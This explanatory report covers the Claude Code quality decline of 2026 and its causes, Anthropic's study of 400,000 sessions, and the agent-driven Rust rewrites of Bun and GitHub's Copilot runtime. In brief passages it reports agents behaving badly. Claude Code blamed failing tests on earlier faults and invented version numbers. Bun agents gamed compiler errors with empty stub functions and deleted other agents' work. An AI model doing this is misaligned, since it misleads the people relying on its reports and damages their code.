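| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
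|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it is more likely to damage the code around the edit. In March, for example, Claude Code sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it. It also stopped early more often, asked for permission to continue, and blamed failing tests on faults it said predated its changes.

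Vanik attributed the decline to Anthropic cutting the model's reasoning, and said the company had then hidden the evidence. Between 5 and 12 March, the text of the reasoning disappeared from his logs, but each block still had a string of characters attached, called a signature. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97 with the reasoning's length, so Vanik used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden blocks. The median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month, and was about 600 after 12 March.

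The proposed link between the two findings is plausible. A model needs some reasoning to plan which files to read, recall a project's rules and check an edit against them. With less reasoning, it may go straight to the edit. In the forum discussion under Cherny's reply, Vanik said that Anthropic was varying how much the model reasoned for subscription customers according to server load. He put the reasoning at about a tenth of its former depth, even at the maximum effort setting, though his own estimates work out to about a quarter.

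### Cherny's replies

Cherny, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, answered that the change in early March hid the model's reasoning but did not alter it. He said that Claude Code no longer had to produce summaries of the reasoning, which reduced delays, and that users could turn the summaries back on. He suggested that Claude may have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs.

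That reply doesn't account for the signature estimates, which were designed to work without the missing text and showed that most of the fall came before any text was hidden. Cherny pointed to two changes to explain that earlier fall. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn instead of giving it a fixed budget. In early March, it had also lowered the default effort. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to affect the February figures.

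A few hours later, Cherny had read five transcripts from another dissatisfied user and found evidence of a fault. Cherny reported that the user's effort setting was already high, but adaptive thinking had sometimes given the model too little reasoning. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented a software version, part of a commit's identifier and a list of packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny recommended turning adaptive thinking off while Anthropic investigated. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and still got poor results.

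### The three causes

Anthropic's account of 23 April attributed the decline to the lower default effort, a bug that erased reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. It did not mention adaptive thinking.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
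| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because at high effort Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, and it used up customers' allowances quickly. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change in a dialog and in its release notes, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces. Most users kept the new default. One user who replied to Cherny did not notice the change until the quality of the work collapsed, and then spent about a day repairing the damage.

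Anthropic says it returned to high effort on 7 April, but its *Changelog* (2026) lists the change that day only for business plans and for customers who pay by usage or connect through a cloud provider. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it in a version released on 22 April, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, so they seem to have had the lower effort setting for two weeks longer than Anthropic's account suggests.

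The bug came from an attempt to save money on resumed sessions. Anthropic temporarily keeps a processed copy of a session's history, called a cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the same text each time the agent resends it. The copy expires after an hour without activity, and Anthropic must then process the whole history again. The engineers decided to remove the model's old reasoning once, when a session resumed after such a break, to shorten the first request. By mistake, Claude Code kept removing it at every turn until the session ended, leaving only the most recent block of reasoning.

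Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks the agent to tidy up a module. The model works out that one function must keep its name because another program calls it, and leaves that function alone. A few turns later, the history still contains the edits but not the reasoning behind them, so the model may rename the function. This hypothetical case fits the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. The constant removal of reasoning also meant that the history no longer matched the cached copy, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

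Heavy users of Claude Code were especially likely to be affected. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 sessions waiting at the time, and estimated that he spent more time in sessions he had left for an hour or longer than in new ones.

The third change came with Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final response, unless the task needed more detail. Together with other changes to the instructions, these limits made the code worse. Visible text can also help a model work through a problem, and Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems.

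### What the causes leave unexplained

None of the three causes accounts for most of the change in Vanik's logs. Reads per edit had fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The bug appeared only in the last week of the data, and the instruction to be brief came after the data ended. Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, and Cherny's second reply gives some reason to suspect it.

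The logs also have limitations. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the sessions at the end of January must have used an older model, and part of the contrast may be between two models. The starting period also has far fewer edits. The analysis gives 72 edits as 6.2% of the total, or about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 from 8 to 23 March. Reads per edit had already dropped from 21.8 in the first week to 6.3 in the second, when Vanik was happy with the results, so the measure evidently depends heavily on what the agent is working on.

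Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to running five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Having less attention for each session could have caused some of the extra interruptions and corrections. The expansion came too late to explain the drop in February.

Some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they look. Vanik's script for catching the agent when it tried to stop early triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but he wrote it in response to that behaviour, so it probably wasn't running earlier. The analysis also reports 80 times as many requests to the model in March as in February, but the February count of 1,498 is probably incomplete, because the other figures imply about 16,000 tool calls in the fortnight to 12 February alone.

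Vanik's agent probably did get worse at his work, and the logs record the apparent decline in far more detail than most complaints do. But a new model, adaptive thinking, lower effort and a different workload all arrived within about five weeks, so the logs can't separate their effects.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing computing power, and they had some grounds for this. In late March the company had made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times, expressly to manage demand, and it expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. It had also suffered outages. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports a statement from Anthropic that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

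Vanik's data gives the theory little support. If Anthropic had been cutting reasoning when its servers were busy, one would expect more reasoning outside American working hours. But after 8 March, he estimated about 18% less reasoning in the evening and at night than between 9am and 5pm on the US west coast. Some late hours looked better, but the estimate for the best one was based on only 13 blocks of reasoning. According to the analysis, the pattern is not a clear case for working off-peak, but the variation between hours is still a sign of rationing.

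Lower effort uses fewer tokens, which saves customers time and saves Anthropic computing power. Anthropic could have chosen it because it was short of capacity or because customers complained about delays. Users could not tell which from the agent's behaviour, and Anthropic's denial is hard for outsiders to check. The bug doesn't raise the same question, because it wasted computing power by forcing Anthropic to process histories again.

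There is less evidence that Anthropic had weakened the model itself. Anthropic says the three changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, through which other software uses the models. A few people in the Hacker News discussion reported the same shortcuts from Claude in other harnesses, including GitHub Copilot. The three changes can't explain those cases. They may have been due to Opus 4.6's usual behavior, another fault, or ordinary bad luck that people noticed more once many were talking about a decline.

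### Why Anthropic's checks missed it

Anthropic had seen that medium effort reduced capability somewhat and had judged the loss acceptable. It misjudged what users wanted, and a more accurate benchmark might not have changed the decision.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and the company's own use of Claude Code. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Benchmark tasks normally run without a break, so adding more of them would not have revealed it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to diagnose. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore failed to reproduce it even when they tested the public version, and took more than a week to find the cause.

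Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. Someone who knows that a bug exists can choose the right material to provide, so this is only modest evidence that Opus 4.7 would have caught it in March.

Anthropic tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks and found no decline in its usual evaluations. During the investigation, it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

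### How many tasks it takes to see a 3-point drop

The variation between runs can easily hide a small decline. Suppose an agent passes 80% of 500 tasks, and treat each result as independent of the others. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the score, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

When two runs are compared, both have chance error, so the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of a single run, or about 2.5 points. If a change to the harness really lowers the pass rate by 3 points, the drop is only 1.2 standard errors. Two runs of an unchanged agent would show a drop at least that large about one time in eight.

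Researchers often look for a difference of at least two standard errors. For a 3-point drop to be that large, the standard error has to be 1.5 points, which requires

n = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.015² ≈ 1,400 tasks

Even with 1,400 tasks, the measured drop would be smaller than two standard errors about half the time by chance. Anthropic would need roughly 2,800 tasks for each version to detect the drop 80% of the time.

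Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the error, because many tasks are so easy or so hard that their result never changes. If 10% of results differ between runs, the standard error of the difference over 500 tasks is √(0.10/500), or about 1.4 points, which is just small enough for a 3-point drop to reach two standard errors. The 10% is realistic, since repeated runs changed 13% of the results on Liu and Han's hardest tasks. Repeating every task several times reduces the error further, but a company that wants to test each line of its instructions on each model soon needs many thousands of runs.

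A wider set of evaluations also produces more false alarms. If nothing has really changed, 20 independent evaluations have a 37% chance of producing at least one drop of two standard errors or more. Anthropic did not publish the number of evaluations or tasks behind its 3% figure. However, the same drop appeared in two models, so it is less likely to be due to chance, and removing one instruction did little harm if the company was wrong.

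Outsiders made the opposite mistake and treated noise as a decline. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%, and its rank from second to tenth. The first test used six tasks and the second used 30. The software researcher Paul Calcraft compared scores on the six tasks the tests shared and found a drop from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one result. VentureBeat concluded that the benchmark claim was overstated, though this doesn't mean users were wrong about their own work.

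Other figures from the time don't settle how large the decline was. Nolan reports that Veracode, a code security company, found vulnerabilities in 52% of Opus 4.7's tasks, about the same as the 51% and 50% for two older Claude models. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. That is much larger than Anthropic's 3%, but Anthropic's figure covered only the instruction to be brief. Anthropic has not published an estimate for the other two causes or for all three together. The effect must have varied widely, since someone who used high effort and never left a session idle would have avoided both March problems.

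### The complaints of August and September 2025

Claude's quality had also fallen the year before. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, three bugs in the systems that run the models caused that decline, so it affected the API as well as Claude Code.

The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. It began on 5 August 2025, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of bad responses while others noticed nothing.

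The second bug, from 25 August, occasionally made the model produce very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The third involved a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens, which on some of Anthropic's chips could leave out the most likely one. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem.

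Both episodes began with scattered complaints that looked like ordinary dissatisfaction. Each time, several faults overlapped and affected different users at different times. Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still pass the task. Privacy rules also limited how much engineers could see of conversations that users had not reported. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. Checking only the servers could not have caught the 2026 faults, which were in Claude Code.

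Complaints don't always have such a cause. The Decoder reports that when users said in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had become worse, Anthropic found no widespread problem and had not changed the model or the way it ran. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* mentions another possible explanation, that people get used to a new model and start to notice its flaws. This could have contributed in 2026 too, but it can't explain why an agent forgot its reasons after the user took a lunch break.

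After the 2026 episode, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to test every change to the standing instructions on each model and to introduce risky changes gradually. Some users wanted more, including a reader quoted by InfoQ (2026), who objected that Anthropic had published benchmark scores with one set of instructions and then changed the instructions without notice. The reader asked Anthropic to at least announce such changes.

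## What 400,000 Claude Code sessions show

Vanik's logs record one engineer's work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study found that sessions succeeded more often when the user knew the subject, and that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. A language model made most of the judgements behind these results, including whether each session had succeeded.

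### How a model classified the sessions

The study covers interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent take turns. These sessions took place in the terminal, in Claude Code's desktop app or on Claude's website. The sample averages only 1.7 sessions per person, so it provides little evidence of how any one user's results changed.

The model used each transcript to classify the session as one of nine kinds of work. Over the whole period, 26% of sessions were for fixing something broken, 25% for building something new, and 5% for testing code or directing other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, such as deploying or configuring it, and 14% were for planning or understanding existing code. The remaining 13% were for producing data analysis or documents.

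Anthropic checked some of these labels against automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. It is much harder to check whether a session succeeded. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex to treat human labels as correct, so it compared its classifiers with a strong reference model. Their labels matched on most sessions, though the classifiers and the reference model could have made the same mistakes.

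### Who decides what

The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions concern what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions concern which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

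A count of decisions doesn't show how much each side contributed. The website founder's storage job probably succeeded because of a single planning decision, to leave the encryption until later.

The 30% of planning decisions that Claude made may also include some that users never meant to hand over. Claude Code made a planning decision when it removed a collection from the founder's catalogue page, and the founder disagreed.

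A typical session had about four user prompts, and Claude took around ten actions after each. The number of actions was about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

### Judged success and verified success

Anthropic measured success in two ways because it couldn't ask users whether they got what they wanted. For "judged success", a model classifies the user's outcome as success, partial success or failure based on the whole transcript. "Verified success" also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a commit that matches the request, a passing test suite or the user's explicit confirmation. The success rates exclude the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

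The model judges success from the transcript, so it can miss anything that goes wrong outside it. If the agent reports that a feature works and the user leaves without trying it, the model may count the session as a success. It may notice a contradiction in the output of the agent's commands, but only if the agent ran something that exposed the fault. The risk is considerable, given how often Yang and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in agents' reports.

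Counting only verified successes excludes some of these cases, but it also excludes good work. A session can succeed without leaving hard evidence if the user asks how an old module works, gets a clear answer and closes the terminal without comment, or commits the agent's change by hand the next day. Hard evidence can also mislead, because an agent's work can pass its tests and still not do what the user asked.

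In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and at least partial success 89% of the time. The share of sessions in which they got what they wanted could lie almost anywhere between those figures.

### Expertise and recovery from trouble

The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person. A senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language is a beginner at that task. An accountant who has never used Python can be an expert at a Python task if they know exactly which accounting rules the script must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

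A session "hit trouble" if the transcript contained strong evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or user complaints. The table compares sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, and separates software workers from everyone else.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
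| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Failed after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. Anthropic calls the sessions in the last row "abandoned" and concludes that novices are more likely to give up. That is plausible, but a failed session about data or server settings might never have needed any code.

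Part of the gap in verified success may come from how Anthropic measured it. A user who asks Claude to run the tests gets a higher expertise rating and also produces the evidence that verified success requires. A session that goes badly may also make its user look less expert, because Claude has more reason to correct them. The measurement may also understate the gap, since a novice may accept faulty work that an expert would reject. The gap in partial success doesn't depend on hard evidence, so the whole pattern is less likely to be an artefact.

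Experts also got more work out of each prompt. Claude took about 12 actions and wrote 3,200 words per prompt for experts, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. After controlling for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more text, or about 41% and 63% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the raw difference therefore reflects what experts work on and which models they use.

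These results don't necessarily contradict METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down more on tasks they knew well. METR compared how long tasks took with and without AI, while Anthropic measured only how sessions with AI ended. An expert may succeed more often with an agent than a novice does and still gain less from it, because the expert would also have done well alone.

Occupation made less difference than expertise. Among sessions that produced code, people outside software occupations reached verified success 29% of the time, five percentage points below software workers, and at least partial success 88% of the time, one point below. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers. They may be good at directing an agent, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence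 of success. The model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

### Why fewer sessions went on fixing code

The fall in fixing suggests that agents were producing fewer bugs. The changes in the other kinds of work give some idea of how far that is true. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the shares Anthropic reports.

| Kind of work | October 2025 | April 2026 |
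|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33% | 19% |
| Operating software | 14% | 21% |
| Writing documents and analysing data | about 10% | about 20% |
| Building, testing, planning and exploring | about 43% | about 40% |

The number of fixing sessions may not have fallen. If it had stayed the same while total sessions grew by 74%, their share would still have dropped from 33% to 19%. Use of coding agents was growing quickly in these months. Anthropic says the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

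New uses explain only part of the drop in fixing. If people had done the same programming as before and just added more documents, data analysis and server work, the last row would have fallen in the same proportion as fixing, to about 25%, but it barely changed. For every 100 sessions of building, testing, planning and exploring, there were about 77 fixing sessions in October and 48 in April.

Better agents could have caused this relative fall by introducing fewer bugs or by fixing more of them in the session that created them. Each session gets a single label, so when Claude introduces and repairs a bug while building a feature, the session doesn't count as fixing.

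A change in who uses Claude Code could have had the same effect. Managers, salespeople and lawyers were the fastest-growing groups outside software, and someone who starts a new project has no old code to repair. Engineers may also have moved repairs into automated pipelines like Luu's. The study excludes unattended runs, so bugs fixed in them would not be counted.

The strongest sign that agents improved is that success rates rose over the seven months for both software workers and everyone else, so a change in the mix of the two groups can't explain the rise. But users may have learned to give better instructions or chosen more suitable jobs, and only a test that gives old and new agents the same tasks could rule that out. The fixing share is also a poor measure of monthly reliability. It ended at 19% in April 2026, when faults in the harness made Claude Code worse for part of the month.

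### The rise in task value

A model estimated the value of each session's work as its price on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The average rose by 27% between October and April. Anthropic considers the estimates too coarse to read as dollar amounts and uses them mainly to compare tasks over time.

The estimates also rose within each of the main kinds of work, by 43% for building, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing. A shift towards more expensive kinds of work therefore doesn't explain the rise. People were evidently giving Claude larger or harder jobs than before, perhaps because the agent had become more capable, because they had come to trust it more, or because new users brought different work. A model may also estimate a higher price for a session simply because more happens in it.

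Unlike the value estimates in METR's survey, the price is based only on the job, so it doesn't show whether Claude did the job well or whether the user needed it.

### What Anthropic could not see

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the finding that people without programming jobs do almost as well as engineers is good advertising for it. Outsiders can't examine the transcripts. The company acknowledges several weaknesses in the study, including that it can't tell whether anyone used the code after the session ended. This is a serious gap because much of the agent-written code in the SWE-chat sessions never reached a commit.

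The data leave out unattended runs, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity. This omission matters more as agents become more independent. Unattended agents may fail more often because nobody corrects them, or less often because people automate only jobs that already work well. The 70% figure for planning decisions applies only to sessions with a person present.

### How much of their own code the laboratories leave to agents

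AI companies have also published figures about their own engineers, who have early access to the tools and a strong incentive to use them. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives three figures for new code that AI generated and people then reviewed. In late October 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reported Anthropic's figure from its stock market listing documents. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) covers the figure from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

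| Company and date | What the company counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | New code generated by AI and reviewed by people | 25% |
| Google, autumn 2025 | New code generated by AI and reviewed by people | 50% |
| Google, 2026 | New code generated by AI and reviewed by people | 75% |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Code contributions written by Claude | over 90% |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Code changes that a person steered or contributed to | about 88% |

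The last two figures are compatible. If an engineer describes a change in two sentences and an agent writes all 300 lines, AI has written 100% of the code, but a person has still steered the change. Claude Code's users work in much the same way, making most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions. By DeepMind's figure, about 12% of changes needed no such steering, and that percentage is a better indication of how often agents work alone than the share of code they write.

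The amount of code is an even weaker guide to progress. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same listing, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But METR's team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at only about twice their previous pace. Agents can write far more code than a project needs, and writing code is only part of making a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into research and engineering, and engineering includes overseeing the training as well as writing code.

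Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates, using ratings from the company's own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, Claude did large parts under close human direction. The gap between 26% and 90% again suggests that agents took over writing code well before they could manage whole tasks.

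DeepMind was more cautious in October, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of it. On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which could be important without yet speeding up the whole process. The tools may also have improved between the two statements, but Kavukcuoglu was explaining a fast run of product releases and had reason to stress the gains.

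Google says agents and developers working together completed a complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier, according to The Decoder. A code migration moves existing software to a new system or language.

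## Rewriting large programs with agents: Bun and GitHub's Copilot agent

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the Rust version passed its whole test suite after 11 days. In September GitHub described a similar move to Rust, which took about three and a half months, for the software behind its Copilot agent. Both jobs were far larger than the tasks in METR's trials, but each started from a working program that defined what the new code had to do.

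### Why Sumner wanted to leave Zig

Bun gets over 22 million downloads a month, and both Claude Code and OpenCode run on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) traces many of Bun's crashes to mistakes in managing memory. Zig programmers have to specify when to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program's memory use keeps growing. Releasing the same piece twice, or using it after it has been released, can crash the program. Rust normally releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

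Sumner thought a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year, during which they couldn't improve anything else. Such estimates are often too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that developers keep adding features to the old program, which the new one then needs too, so a nine-month plan can take over two years. The rewrite with AI took 11 days, which left much less time for the old program to change.

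Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5.

### Dividing the work among 64 agents

Sumner chose to translate every file as literally as possible and tidy the result later. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents then worked out and recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust code, unlike Zig code, often has to state. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

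Each file went through four agents. One wrote the Rust, two looked for faults in it, and the fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers couldn't see the first agent's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found a bug in code that compiled and looked plausible. The code passed a block of memory to a library, but Rust would have released the block immediately and the library would have released it again later.

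The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. The agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran Git commands that set aside or deleted the others' unfinished changes. A separate copy for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and made four copies, with 16 agents working in each. At their peak the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

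The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up by component. Some agents "fixed" functions by replacing their contents with empty stand-ins, or wrote long comments to justify a workaround. Claude Code had taken similar shortcuts in the Alberta researcher's project. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He generally corrected the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

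### How the tests determined when the port was finished

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check the program's behaviour from outside, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. The agents took failing tests in batches and fixed the code until the tests passed.

Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. On 14 May every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports, and Sumner merged the port. He reports that the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

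Sumner personally checked that the tests were running, since a skipped test can look like a success, and tried a number of commands by hand. He also read much of the Rust alongside the original Zig and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences. The merge added over a million lines, so he relied mainly on the tests and the agents' reviews.

The work before the merge would have cost a customer about $165,000, not including Sumner's time or the work that followed. Around 92% of the model's input came from the cache. By 8 July the team had completed 11 rounds of security review with Claude and set up continuous random testing of Bun's parsers, which had led to about 15 further pull requests. The port had taken 11 days, but the Rust version was still a preview then, so preparing it for general release took more than seven weeks.

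Sumner is guessing when he compares the rewrite to a year of work by three engineers, and he says the team would never have done it by hand. By METR's reasoning about new tasks, that comparison probably overstates what the rewrite was worth to Bun.

### Faults that got past the tests

Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The table shows four of them.

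| Zig version | Rust version | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A line that checked for an error also registered a file, and ran in every build | Rust leaves this kind of check out of release builds, so the file was not registered | Live updating of web pages broke in some React projects |
| Ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text files | Stopped with an error | Reading such a file crashed the program |
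| Stored long file names in blocks of 2,048 | Used a temporary value of 64 | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some projects exceeded |
| Processed colour codes before inserting a package's name | Processed them afterwards | The package "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

The file-name fault occurred because the agents never replaced the value 64, which a comment marked as a stand-in until a later phase of the port. A test would have needed hundreds of thousands of file names to expose the fault. The lower limit also exposed an old error in the Zig code. In Rust, this error caused a crash instead of a write to the wrong part of memory.

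In return, the new version fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. When he built the same small project 2,000 times in one process, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory by the end and the new one 0.6. The team also hunted for leaks after the port, so the translation doesn't account for all of the improvement.

Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. The database company Prisma had run into memory leaks and a connection fault with Bun, and one of its engineers reports that the Rust version handled both perfectly. Sumner says Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison checked his own installation of Claude Code and found that it contained Bun 1.4.0, the first version in Rust, which had not yet been released.

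### GitHub's port, one component at a time

Copilot's runtime is a harness that manages sessions, tools and model calls for Copilot's command-line agent and for editors such as Visual Studio Code. It was written in TypeScript and needed Node.js, a separate program that runs JavaScript. GitHub wanted programs written in six programming languages to be able to load the runtime directly, without Node.js.

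Stephen Toub, a senior engineer at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, led the port. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he says a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the port cost about $120,000 in model use and took roughly three weeks of his own time.

Unlike Sumner, Toub's team replaced the program gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The team used N-API, an interface that lets Node.js programs call compiled code, so the remaining TypeScript could work with the finished Rust. Each pull request replaced one component, and GitHub published 135 releases during the work. Users therefore ran parts of the new code long before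 the rewrite was finished, and when something broke, the team had only a few recent replacements to check. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| New Rust code | about 780,000 lines | over 800,000 lines |
| Time | 11 days until the merge | about 14.5 weeks |
| Method | Whole program at once | One component at a time |
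| Model use | $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineer's estimate without agents | Three people for about a year | A whole team for one to two years |

Model use therefore cost about 21 cents per line of Rust for Bun and 15 cents for Copilot. The difference in time is weak evidence about the agents, because GitHub kept releasing its product throughout and Bun's 11 days exclude the weeks of checking after the merge.

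GitHub advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the code and built the connections to other programming languages. Toub's three weeks don't include their time. In GitHub's benchmarks, the new runtime was 3 to 6 times as fast as the old one when it ran as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times as fast when another program loaded it directly. Users still have to turn on direct loading.

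Other companies have reported quick rewrites. According to Engineer's Codex, six engineers at Shopify rebuilt its Shop app in 12 weeks, and X rebuilt its website in under six months. Companies have little reason to publicise rewrites they abandon, so these cases don't show how often such projects succeed. GitHub and Anthropic also sell the agents they used.

### Why translation suits agents

When agents translate a program, they seldom need to ask what the new code should do, because they can look it up in the old code. Users make about 70% of the planning decisions in ordinary Claude Code sessions, but in a literal translation the original programmers have already made most of them. The engineer mainly has to decide how to divide the work and how closely the two versions must match.

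Developers can also use the old program to check the result automatically. In February, Willison (2026) described a port of part of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a web browser. Its developer used Claude Code and Codex to produce about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and required the old and new versions to give byte-for-byte identical output. If an agent misunderstands a function, the outputs will usually differ, and the agent can investigate without asking anyone. The developer still chose what to port and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

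A translation is also easy to divide. The original already has separate files with known connections between them, so an agent working on one file can rely on what the others will provide. This let 64 agents work on Bun at once, though the shared disk and Git commands still caused trouble. Dividing the work also keeps each job small, and agents handle small jobs much better than a long list of changes in a single request.

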